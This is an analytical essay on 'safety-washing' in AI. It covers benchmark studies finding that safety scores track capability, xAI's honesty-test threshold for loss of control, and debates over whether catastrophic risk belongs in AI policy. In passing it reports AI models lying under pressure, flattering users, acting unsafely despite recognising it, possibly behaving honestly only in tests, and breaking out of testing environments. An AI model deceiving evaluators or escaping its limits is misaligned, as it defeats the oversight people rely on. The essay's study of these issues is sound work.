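Suppose a company improves its model so that it makes fewer factual mistakes, follows instructions more closely and handles unusual requests better. Customers pay for these improvements, but when safety is described in terms of reliability, the company can also present them as safety work to regulators, journalists and job applicants. The improvements don't show what the model would do if it could escape human control, so if these audiences conclude that the company has made catastrophe less likely, they give it credit it did not earn. That credit can do harm because officials who think someone is already dealing with a danger have less reason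 to act.

### What counts as washing

*Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a forum post, proposed the term by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how good they are for the environment. Scholl expected that as AI alignment attracted more money and attention, more people would misleadingly present their projects as "alignment-friendly". The post's first example was a new company that wanted to train AI to operate every piece of software with a programming interface, and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl knew the company's plans only from its website and guessed that they would do more harm than good.

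Scholl thought washing could be useful and honest. Hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels probably help the environment a little, and some hoteliers who put them up sincerely care about it.

Others soon used "safety-washing" more broadly, to mean misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that safety is a high priority for a company. A company could do this by setting up a safety team with little power, or by picking whichever theory of safety suits its business. It could also respond to worries about catastrophe by making its chatbot less offensive.

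The term may be older than Scholl's post. One commenter recalled hearing it often while working on AI ethics in 2018, around the time Thomas Metzinger accused the European guidelines of ethics washing. People worried about extinction and people worried about present harms have therefore both used the term, sometimes against each other.

A common reply is that greenwashing is easier to identify than safety-washing. People can measure a company's emissions, but nobody yet knows the right way to make very advanced AI safe, so "safety-washing" may become an insult for research that the speaker dislikes. A researcher who finds the arguments for extinction risk weak and works on faulty medical AI is still making AI safer.

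The reply defends that researcher well, since he or she claims only to be preventing medical errors. It is less helpful to someone who presents the same work as protection against loss of control. Whether an organisation is safety-washing depends on how its claim compares with its work, and an outsider can sometimes judge that without knowing which approach is right. One sign of safety-washing is that ordinary improvements in the model's capabilities would have produced the claimed safety gain.

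### Testing the safety tests

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for that sign in benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. Several of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, so they were checking work done largely in the name of their own cause. They proceeded in three steps:

1. **Score each model's general capability.** They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put the tests on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This single number captured about 71% of the variation.
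2. **Score the same models on a safety benchmark,** adjusted so that a higher score always means safer.
3. **Compare the two rankings** using Spearman's correlation, which is 100% if they are identical, about zero if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

For *n* models without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them are out by one place, so Σ*d*² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%.

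Pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation to capabilities is hard to tell apart from another capability test. Ren and colleagues called correlations below 40% low.

| What the benchmarks test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | 62% to 79% |
| Recognising everyday moral rules | 82% |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −50% |
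| Not telling users what they want to hear | −67% |
| Avoiding bias (three common tests) | −37% to 33% |
| Avoiding popular misconceptions | 81% |
| Scalable oversight | 78% to 89% |
| Judging one's own confidence | 20% or 96%, depending on the measure |
| Coping with older kinds of misleading text | 46% to 82% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals | −43% to −28% |
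| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −88% to −81% |

Scores on roughly half the safety benchmarks mostly tracked model capability, and the amount of computing used in training predicted many of them about as well as capability did. A developer could therefore raise its safety scores on these benchmarks just by training a larger model. More capable models answered moral questions more accurately but behaved no more ethically. They also flattered users more and contained more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

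The two figures for confidence show how much the result depends on the measure. A model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to its answers judges its own accuracy perfectly, and so does a model that is right 95% of the time and assigns 95% confidence. But a popular measure, the Brier score, also penalises a model for being wrong. In its simplest form, it gives the first model a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05. Someone who compares models by Brier score will therefore reward accuracy and mistake it for self-knowledge.

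Scalable oversight, one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, fared especially badly. Researchers want to supervise systems whose work people can no longer judge, but they had no such systems to practise on, so they used hard exam questions. A model gets better at those by becoming more capable. According to Ren and colleagues, people increasingly use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of improving a model's mathematics.

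A property that correlates highly with general capability can still be important, but it will probably improve without special effort, so safety researchers may do more good elsewhere. The correlation also does not discredit a technique that improves one particular model's score, since that model's general capability may not have changed. Most of the bias tests have a low correlation with capability although they have nothing to do with loss of control, so a low correlation does not prove that a test is relevant to catastrophe. The study can therefore expose safety-washing in which a company presents capability as safety, but it will miss a company that presents one kind of safety as another.

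Ren and colleagues went further and called alignment theory, the tradition of reasoning from imagined future dangers to present research, counterproductive. Their data do not support a conclusion that strong. They found that the usual alignment benchmarks measure capability, but theorists who worry about competent agents with the wrong goals would expect this, because such agents can score well on tests of competence. For example, the agent that collected useless keys would have done well on its training tasks.

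### What later studies found

More recent work confirms that safety scores need careful interpretation, but their link with capability varies by benchmark. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for AI agents. General knowledge predicted how well a model did ordinary customer-service tasks, with a correlation of 0.60 (60% on the earlier scale). It hardly predicted resistance to jailbreaks (0.08). In fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak secrets, more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse (−0.44). When Wang and colleagues added newer models, that correlation shrank to −0.16, but the data were too noisy to establish whether the relationship had changed.

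They also found benchmarks that a careless or weak model can pass. In one of them, R-Judge, a model labels records of an agent's behaviour as safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π). With 52.7% of records unsafe, that is 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested. Another benchmark, AgentHarm, gives agents harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the least capable models, came first among the 18 models that Wang and colleagues could compare on three benchmarks. A model can therefore appear safe because it is incompetent, which is the reverse of the problem that Ren and colleagues described.

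*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 benchmarks. In several, agents recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway. The paper also reports preliminary evidence from some benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own.

For catastrophic risk, the omissions in benchmarks may matter more than what the benchmarks correlate with. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only risks already identified and 79% relied mainly on pass rates. Only 36 distinguished harms by severity. On a plain pass rate, a model that gives one rude answer in 1,000 scores the same as a model that gives one working recipe for a nerve agent in 1,000.

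Developers of safety benchmarks interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) often did not know how others used their benchmarks, or whether anyone did.

### An honesty test as a limit on loss of control

Ren and colleagues wanted benchmarks that capability alone could not improve, and honesty proved a good subject for one. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by asking a model the same question twice, once neutrally to find out what it believes and once under pressure to lie. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant who must sell tickets to a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model's answer contradicts its belief, it has lied. Across 27 models, training compute correlated positively with accuracy (87%) but negatively with honesty (−60%).

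In August 2025 xAI used the MASK benchmark to set its limit for loss of control, one of the two major categories of risk in its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), along with malicious use. xAI would accept the loss-of-control risk of releasing a model that lied in fewer than half of the MASK tests, and it planned to add further limits later.

The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that the test, which measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to, has almost nothing to do with catastrophe. A model with a secret goal could behave honestly in every test to gain people's trust. The limit of less than 50% lies was also generous. Because models can also evade questions, a model can stay below that limit and still seldom be honest. Grok 2, an older xAI model, had lied in 63% of tests and been honest in only 14%.

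Soon afterwards xAI released a coding model and wrote that its honesty results did "not currently pose serious concerns", because few people would use it as a general assistant. The forum version of the post pointed out that the framework made no exception for coding models. It is also not obvious why there should be one, since an agent that writes and runs software has more opportunity to escape control than a chatbot does.

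xAI has since revised its policy. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), from December, says that it complies with California's law on transparency in frontier AI and covers catastrophic risk as that law defines it. The June 2026 version takes its definition of loss of control from the European code and lists several ways to reduce the risk, including tests of agents in closed environments and monitoring after release. This is better than relying on one honesty test. But the new version also calls exact scenarios of loss of control "speculative", and its passages on the subject give no benchmark or figure, which makes them harder for outsiders to judge than the old limit, poor as that was.

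### The charge from safety engineers

Some safety engineers accuse catastrophic-risk advocates of safety-washing. They say that these advocates and AI companies took the word "safety" from an older profession and ignored what its members had learned.

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology made this case three weeks after the Bletchley summit, in AlgoSoc's *'Safety Washing' at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In Dobbe's view, the summit gave government backing to an agenda about imagined superintelligence and drew attention away from harms people already suffer. The remedies on offer, such as training on human feedback, make a model's output more acceptable and reliable, but they have little to do with safety engineering, which studies how software, operators, managers and surroundings produce accidents together.

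Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, uses two examples to argue that reliability is neither sufficient nor always necessary for safety. A highly reliable facial recognition system is dangerous in the hands of a government that persecutes a minority. Weather forecasts for aircraft are often wrong, but flying remains safe because pilots get live measurements and train for sudden changes. Safety depends on the whole arrangement around a model, so nobody can certify the model as safe without knowing where people will use it. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms.

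This argument also supports the original charge of safety-washing, though Dobbe might not welcome that. People who fear loss of control agree that a reliable model can be dangerous, but they disagree with Dobbe about which danger reliability conceals. Dobbe wrote in 2023 that the real risks of complex models have nothing to do with their capabilities. That claim was already doubtful for misuse, since a model has to know some biology to help with a biological weapon. It became harder to defend in 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's platform from a testing environment, which less capable models could not have done.

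This objection does not undermine Dobbe's remedy. Monitoring, limits on a model's access, and people with authority to intervene are parts of the system around the model, and DeepMind proposed similar measures to deal with models that work against their developers.

### How safe is safe enough?

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make a more specific accusation about risk thresholds. Both work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. They begin with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr left it to experts to estimate how likely a technology is to kill people, and to society to decide, through its democratic institutions, how much of that risk to tolerate. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept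 in daily life.

Engineers then have to show that a system stays within the limit. For a protective device, such as an emergency valve, they use four "safety integrity levels", which range from failing 1% to 10% of the times the device is needed to failing only 0.001% to 0.01% of those times. They present the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

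Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have kept these words but changed their meaning. Google DeepMind, for example, wrote of setting a target for its safeguards based on a safety case. In the older practice, the target is set first, and the safety case shows whether the system meets it. A company that also chooses the target is making a decision that belongs to society. Military buyers who hear the familiar terms may then assume that an AI system has met standards that nobody applied to it.

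They also explain why talk of existential risk might lower standards. Suppose an official believes that delaying a military AI system by a year adds a 1% chance of losing a war in which 100 million people die. The delay would then lead to a million expected deaths, so deploying a system whose errors kill 10,000 people seems justified. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates how a large and uncertain danger can outweigh deaths that are nearly certain.

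The criticism of company thresholds is sound, and some of the people it targets agree with it. Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* for MIRI, which considers superintelligence likely to end in disaster. They examined the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, mostly in versions from early 2025, and found that none of the companies stated how much risk it considered acceptable or planned to estimate the total. They cited nuclear power and NASA as better examples. Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not meet its own standards, but had deleted a commitment to plan its finances for such a pause.

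The explanation for the low standards is less convincing. The official's calculation depends on a race with a rival, and someone who thinks AI itself may cause the catastrophe can use the same calculation to argue for delay. Khlaaf and West can point to people who combined the two concerns, such as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who co-wrote an op-ed in January 2025 on keeping America's advantage in AI. But they also blame the new vocabulary for Vice President Vance's complaint about "hand-wringing", even though he was dismissing the worry about catastrophe.

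Starr's method does not obviously exclude extinction, either. If an AI system had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing everyone, each person's risk would be ten times Starr's upper limit. Khlaaf and West would answer that nobody can verify such a figure. They are right that an AI model has no equivalent of a valve with a known failure rate, because a model, unlike a valve, may recognise a test and behave differently.

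The burden of proof determines whether risks that nobody can measure, such as loss of control, count in policy. These risks are ignored if critics must prove that a model is dangerous. If the developer must instead prove that the model is safe, as with a nuclear plant, the same uncertainty is a reason not to release it. Khlaaf and West want developers of military systems to bear this burden. Applied to the most capable general models, the rule would be stricter than the European code, and many people who fear extinction would welcome it.

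### Does accident framing cause washing?

The cases don't show whether accident framing causes safety-washing or merely permits it, or whether safety-washing would happen under any framing.

Scalable oversight is the best evidence that accident framing helped push safety research towards capabilities work. Amodei had favoured this framing partly because it gave researchers problems they could test on existing systems. In scalable oversight, more capable models did better on the available tests, and the research drifted towards improving models at mathematics. But the same preference for practical tests also produced the benchmarks for jailbreaks and weapons knowledge, which a developer cannot pass by building a larger model. Many scalable oversight researchers were also openly worried about superhuman AI, so they were not trying to avoid the subject. Accident framing may have contributed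 to the drift, but a shortage of suitable systems to study explains it at least as well.

There is better evidence that reliability language makes safety-washing possible. Ren and colleagues give the example of BBQ, a bias benchmark. Half of its questions are ambiguous and test whether a model relies on a stereotype. In the other half, the text contains the answer, so a model only needs to read well, and scores have a 77% correlation with capability. The benchmark's creators included this half as a comparison, but Google DeepMind reported results on it as a measure of safety. This could have happened without any intent to mislead, because "safety" was broad enough to include reading comprehension and no one had to explain which danger the score reduced. The same breadth allowed the American institute to put nuclear weapons and workforce skills in one mandate.

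Ren and colleagues also describe incentives that have little to do with vocabulary. Companies want to look responsible, especially when regulators are watching, and researchers describe their work as safety research to win grants. Work from a well-known safety team also tends to count as safety research whatever it contains.

Companies have the same incentives when everyone talks about catastrophe. The company in Scholl's first example advertised a safe path to general intelligence. xAI named loss of control and then measured something else. At least twelve companies have published policies on severe risks from their most advanced models, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that tests such models. When outside reviewers rated policies of this kind in 2025, every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate.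 On loss of control, most companies described open research questions instead of the safeguards they needed. Some may have been candid about an unsolved problem, which is the opposite of safety-washing, but discussing catastrophic risk explicitly did not guarantee a substantive policy.

Critics could object to xAI's honesty test within weeks because xAI had said the test was meant to address loss of control. If the company had promised only a "safe and reliable" model, its goal of a lie rate below 50% would have been just a weak quality target, and nobody could have shown that it failed to address loss of control.

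## The argument that catastrophic risk was rightly left out

People who accuse companies or governments of safety-washing usually assume that catastrophic risk belonged on the agenda. Others think officials were right to leave it out. They say that the evidence was thin when governments wrote their frameworks, that other harms were already hurting people, that rules have to be based on something measurable, and that talk of extinction mostly helped large AI companies. Few of them claim that catastrophe is impossible.

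### The state of the evidence

An official who set catastrophic risk aside in 2016 was following respectable advice. That September, a Stanford University panel of 17 experts reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) that it had found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The panel pointed out that nobody had built a machine with lasting goals of its own. It advised governments to acquire expertise in AI and fund research on fairness, security, privacy and social effects, roughly the subjects that later frameworks covered.

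In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally that governments have to set priorities among risks. Governments give little attention to the risk of an alien invasion, for example. Narayanan and Kapoor say that astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics and past impacts, but that nobody has a comparable basis for estimating existential risk from AI.

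However, an unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high. The comparison with aliens is also weak, because companies are spending billions of dollars to develop advanced AI. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a range of estimates. The White House favoured a similar approach in 2016, and here too such policies can miss research on controlling very advanced AI.

### Present victims and measurable rules

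Someone who loses a job offer to a biased program, or finds their face in fake pornography, can bring evidence to a regulator, which nobody can yet do for extinction. A committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The article also argues that wealthy countries worry about future suffering while disinformation campaigns have already done damage in poorer countries such as Kenya. But the Lords committee also thought that catastrophic risks, though less likely, could not be ruled out, partly because there are no early-warning indicators.

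In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) argues that laws should target failures people can observe, so that legislators need not decide whether superintelligence is coming. People who will never agree on the probability of extinction can still agree that driverless cars should obey speed limits. Companies would have to meet measurable standards instead of drafting pledges about doomsday. Kasirzadeh also wants a confidential database of near misses, like aviation's, and expects standards to tighten as engineers learn from failures, as they did for aircraft.

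Most safety rules do develop this way, but the approach works only for failures that leave people able to learn from them. A danger that gets no research money also stays hard to measure, and officials can then cite that difficulty as a reason to leave it out again. Kasirzadeh proposes putting other risks first while keeping catastrophes "on the radar", which is a milder position than leaving them out.

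### Who gains from talk of extinction

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* opposed talk of an AI doomsday, saying that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The philosopher Huw Price quotes this passage to criticise it in *Big bang, low bar* (2024).

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed this argument step by step. According to the argument, talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms through four effects: it attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not exist. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

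Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that growth. Executives in other industries have long had influence, and tobacco and energy companies used theirs to play down risks. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues call the distraction claims "largely unsupported", though they accept that some trade-offs are real. The group is not neutral, because one of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks.

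The European code of practice gives critics of the companies a better example. xAI accepted its safety chapter but not the parts on transparency and copyright. So at least one company found duties about catastrophe easier to accept than duties about present concerns. Meta rejected the whole code, so not every company fits this pattern. Even when a company does profit from a warning, the warning may still be correct.

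### The welcome for Paris

The closing statement of the February 2025 Paris summit left out catastrophic harm, which pleased several commentators. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, Mark MacCarthy (2025), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, called the summit a chance to marginalise existential risk "once and for all". He thinks officials never really shared the fear of extinction. He argues that the open letters of 2023 left them embarrassed to endorse science fiction but afraid to dismiss it, so they settled on the "malleable" term "AI safety", which let them discuss cyberattacks and disinformation while placating people who feared extinction. If he is right, officials had little real concern about extinction that could be diluted.

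MacCarthy wants loss of control left out, but not all catastrophic risk. He counts AI that helps non-experts make biological weapons, which could kill millions, among the real dangers, and he wants testing institutes to keep working on bias as well. But the Paris statement, which he wished the United States and Britain had signed, mentioned neither loss of control nor weapons. He also praised Britain for renaming its AI Safety Institute to match its "actual focus on real risks", although the institute continued to work on loss of control.

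The economist Daron Acemoglu (2025) liked the Paris summit for another reason. He found it "a breath of fresh air" to discuss what people want from AI while Silicon Valley and the US government were calling for acceleration. Vice President Vance, who attended the summit, was among those calling for acceleration.

In *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"*, Andrew Ng (2025), a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, argues for using the term "responsible AI" instead of "AI safety". He compares AI to a laptop, which people can use well or badly. Nobody campaigns for "laptop safety", he argues, because the danger lies in how people use the laptop. A badly built aeroplane, by contrast, may crash even with a skilled and attentive pilot. Ng thinks AI is more like the laptop, and that the term "responsible AI" reminds people of their duty not to build or use harmful applications.

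The comparison shows where the two sides disagree. If an AI system does only what its user asks, Ng is right. If it can competently pursue a goal that neither its maker nor its user intended, like the agent that went on collecting useless keys, the fault lies in its construction and the system belongs in the same category as the aeroplane. Ng's choice of words therefore depends on his estimate of the danger. In 2023 he saw no "meaningful risk" of extinction from AI, as Fox Business' *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no 'meaningful risk'* reported. He also believes that the Bletchley summit slowed European AI without making anyone safer, but offers no evidence.

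The new vocabulary did not protect the subject in Washington. A month after Ng's letter, NIST removed both "responsible AI" and "AI safety" from its instructions to its research partners.

### What "AI safety" should mean

A more philosophical defence of broad frameworks rests on the definition of AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject both the catastrophic and the engineering conceptions of the field, and propose that a research project belongs to it if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. By this definition, governments that added bias and privacy concerns to their frameworks were correcting a mistake.

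They judge definitions by two tests. The first is whether a definition explains why the field's typical projects belong together. Much of this research has no special connection with catastrophe. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. The second test is whether the definition helps to reduce harm. They argue that a research community that ranks projects by the harm they would prevent should do better than one that considers only catastrophes or only engineering methods.

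Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority under the definition. It would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect that it would not. But when the possible loss is very large, the ranking can depend on a change in probability too small to measure, so the definition does not settle whether this work should come first. The definition also does not support leaving catastrophic risk out, since a framework that omits mass death does not cover all harm.

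In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Laura Fearnley and Ibrahim Habli of the University of York describe the same broadening without endorsing it. They borrow a theory from psychology that words for harm gradually come to cover milder cases and new kinds of case. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated aggression among children and now includes shunning a colleague. They start from safety science, where a safe system is one without unacceptable risk to health, property or the environment. In their account, "AI safety" has spread from there to milder harms, such as damage to emotional wellbeing, and to new kinds of harm, including both systemic injustice and existential risk.

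On Fearnley and Habli's account, catastrophe is itself a late addition to the meaning of "safety". That is persuasive for fears about humanity losing its autonomy, but less so for extinction, which is plainly a harm to health. The two authors decline to call the term's expansion progress or regress. It encourages people to consider how risks interact and forces developers to specify which harms they have dealt with. But it has also set researchers against one another, and if everything becomes a safety issue, the word stops being useful.

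### What researchers actually study

*Concept Creep* relies partly on a literature review that traces AI safety back to engineering. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) instead begins the history with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose concerns *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned into a technical agenda.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 papers. On 1 November 2023, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers on AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers and added 117 by following references from 11 influential works. They then removed papers that were off the subject or too specialised.

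The review sorted the risks in its 383 papers into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, meaning that a model fails on corrupted or unusual data. The least common was "undesirable behavior", which contains the few papers that directly discuss existential risk. Kasirzadeh reports that roughly two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested practical techniques. The review concludes that AI safety extends older safety engineering and that people are wrong to equate it with preventing extinction.

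The finding partly reflects the search method. A search for "robust" will return many papers on robustness, whatever risks their authors worry about. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the search also missed most preprints, company research and forum posts, where much of the discussion of catastrophe takes place. A paper can also be about extinction without mentioning it. Another of the eight types, "lack of control enforcement", includes agents whose goals differ from what people want. Researchers who adopted accident framing in 2016 deliberately wrote about catastrophe in these terms, so a count of explicit mentions will miss some of their work.

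A follow-up, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), partly fills the gap. It compared 1,780 safety papers, now including work from AI companies and research institutes, with 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. Words for catastrophic risk were among those that most clearly distinguished the safety papers. The two groups have also grown more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics, though the spread of AI writing tools may explain some of the recent similarity.

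### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

If warnings about extinction made people care less about bias or lost jobs, officials would have a practical reason to leave those warnings out of AI policy. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

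In each experiment, some participants read five news headlines about existential risk, each with a short introduction. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated AI's capabilities, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how serious those outcomes would be.

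The table shows the effect of the headlines about existential risk. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, about three would appear statistically significant by chance even if no effect existed, so the researchers also corrected for the number of tests. Bold figures remained significant after the correction.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
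| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | **+0.28** | | **+0.25** |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | **+0.18** | | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would be serious (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The only sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger June experiment. Adding a paragraph on extinction to a government's AI policy is therefore unlikely to make the public indifferent to bias.

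Some people who worry about catastrophe drew a stronger conclusion from the experiments. The forum post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites them as evidence that worry about one AI risk usually increases worry about others. The February result fits that view, but the evidence was weaker in June. The evidence that the two worries do not compete is stronger than the evidence that each increases the other.

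The results also give some support to leaving catastrophic risk out. Even after reading about catastrophe, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, and more capable of it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health than when it is about extinction. Advocates who want public support therefore have a reason to talk about nearer harms, as some of them chose to talk about accidents in 2016.

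Neither study tested officials with a fixed budget. A reader can worry about two kinds of risk at once, but a testing institute with a small budget cannot hire specialists in everything, so focusing on either kind may still distract it from the other.

### How unlikely is unlikely enough?

Price replies to *Nature* that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing seven people, NASA's managers were aiming for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests commercial aviation as a crude standard. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight.

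Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. That is 500,000 times Price's limit. The comparison is loose because Price's limit is for a single flight and the survey figure is for a whole technology, but the researchers could have overestimated the risk by a factor of 10,000 and it would still be well above the limit. By this standard, Luciano Floridi, who reportedly threatened to leave the European expert group over its long-term passage, would have had to be almost certain that intelligent machines would not be built, rather than just find them implausible.

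The usual objection is "Pascal's mugging", the worry that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can demand anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny, but that answer relies on expert estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. A better answer is that AI risk, unlike the mugger's threat, has some evidence behind it. Researchers have already observed agents that competently pursue the wrong goal, which is part of the mechanism that could lead to catastrophe.

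Price's principle is also less demanding than it may seem. It requires officials to keep watching a danger but does not specify how much to spend or what to forbid. The European guidelines arguably meet it because they call for regular assessments, but the OECD principles do not.

Some sceptics reply that people will have time to act later. Before an AI system could threaten humanity, they say, someone would have to build it, automate the economy that supplies its power and chips, or give it access to weapons, and people could stop at any of these points. Swoboda and colleagues think stopping before superintelligence is more promising than stopping after it, because a system that plans and persuades better than people could get around later safeguards. Even stopping early requires acting quickly, and the EU took more than five years to go from first proposing the AI Act to enforcing its rules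 on general-purpose models.

### What changed by 2026

In 2016, Stone and colleagues saw little cause for alarm, mainly because no machine had lasting goals of its own. That reason has weakened. Companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and some of these agents have gone beyond the limits their developers set, as in the break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models in the summer of 2026.

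Nobody died in these break-ins, and a sceptic can fairly call them security failures. They do not show how likely extinction is, but they make loss of control much harder to dismiss as science fiction. They are also the kind of observable failure that Kasirzadeh wants rules to address. The European code already includes such a rule, a duty to report a model that copies its own weights. An inspector can check for such copying as readily as for a biased loan decision.

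It would be unfair to judge the frameworks of 2016 to 2019 by events their drafters could not have known about. The governments at the Paris summit have less of an excuse, because many of them had warned in Seoul nine months earlier of models that evade human oversight.

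## The view that broad agendas keep a foothold in government

A policy framework that never mentions catastrophe may still help prevent one if it gives a government a testing team, a research budget or a law that officials can later apply to catastrophic risk. On this view, the advocates who spoke of accidents and reliability in 2016 accepted some dilution of their concerns in order to get anything at all.

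### What the argument needs

The argument has three steps, each with its own conditions:

1. **Broad language wins agreement.** Officials accept a programme on safe and reliable AI. The wording matters only if the same officials would have refused a programme on human extinction.
2. **Agreement creates capacity.** Agencies hire staff, receive budgets, develop tests and gain legal authority. The agreement has to go beyond vocabulary, and the capacity has to outlast the officials who approved it.
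3. **The capacity turns to catastrophic risk when evidence arrives.** The staff need skills that suit the new danger, somebody has to recognise the evidence, and superiors have to let the staff act on it.

A broad request depends on more steps than an explicit request about extinction, but it may still be more likely to succeed. Suppose officials have a 90% chance of accepting a broad request, an accepted request has a 40% chance of producing lasting capacity, and that capacity has a 50% chance of being redirected to catastrophic risk in time. The broad request then succeeds 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5). An explicit request skips the redirection step, but if officials accept only 10% of such requests, it succeeds 4% of the time (0.1 × 0.4).

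If accepted requests of both kinds are equally likely to produce lasting capacity, the broad one is better whenever

*a* × *t* > *e*,

where *a* and *e* are the chances that officials accept the broad and the explicit request, and *t* is the chance of a later turn. With these invented figures, the explicit request becomes the better choice once officials have more than a 45% chance of accepting it. The case for broad language could therefore have been strong in 2016, when many officials thought of superintelligence as science fiction, and weak by November 2023, when 28 countries signed a declaration containing the word "catastrophic".

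### Reconciling the near term and the long term

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the think tank that later commented on the White House research plan, published the closest version of the argument. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Baum (2016) wrote that nobody has to choose between addressing short-term and long-term threats from AI, because some actions address both. The article appeared in the same month as the White House report that recommended nearly the same policies whether or not fears about superintelligence were correct.

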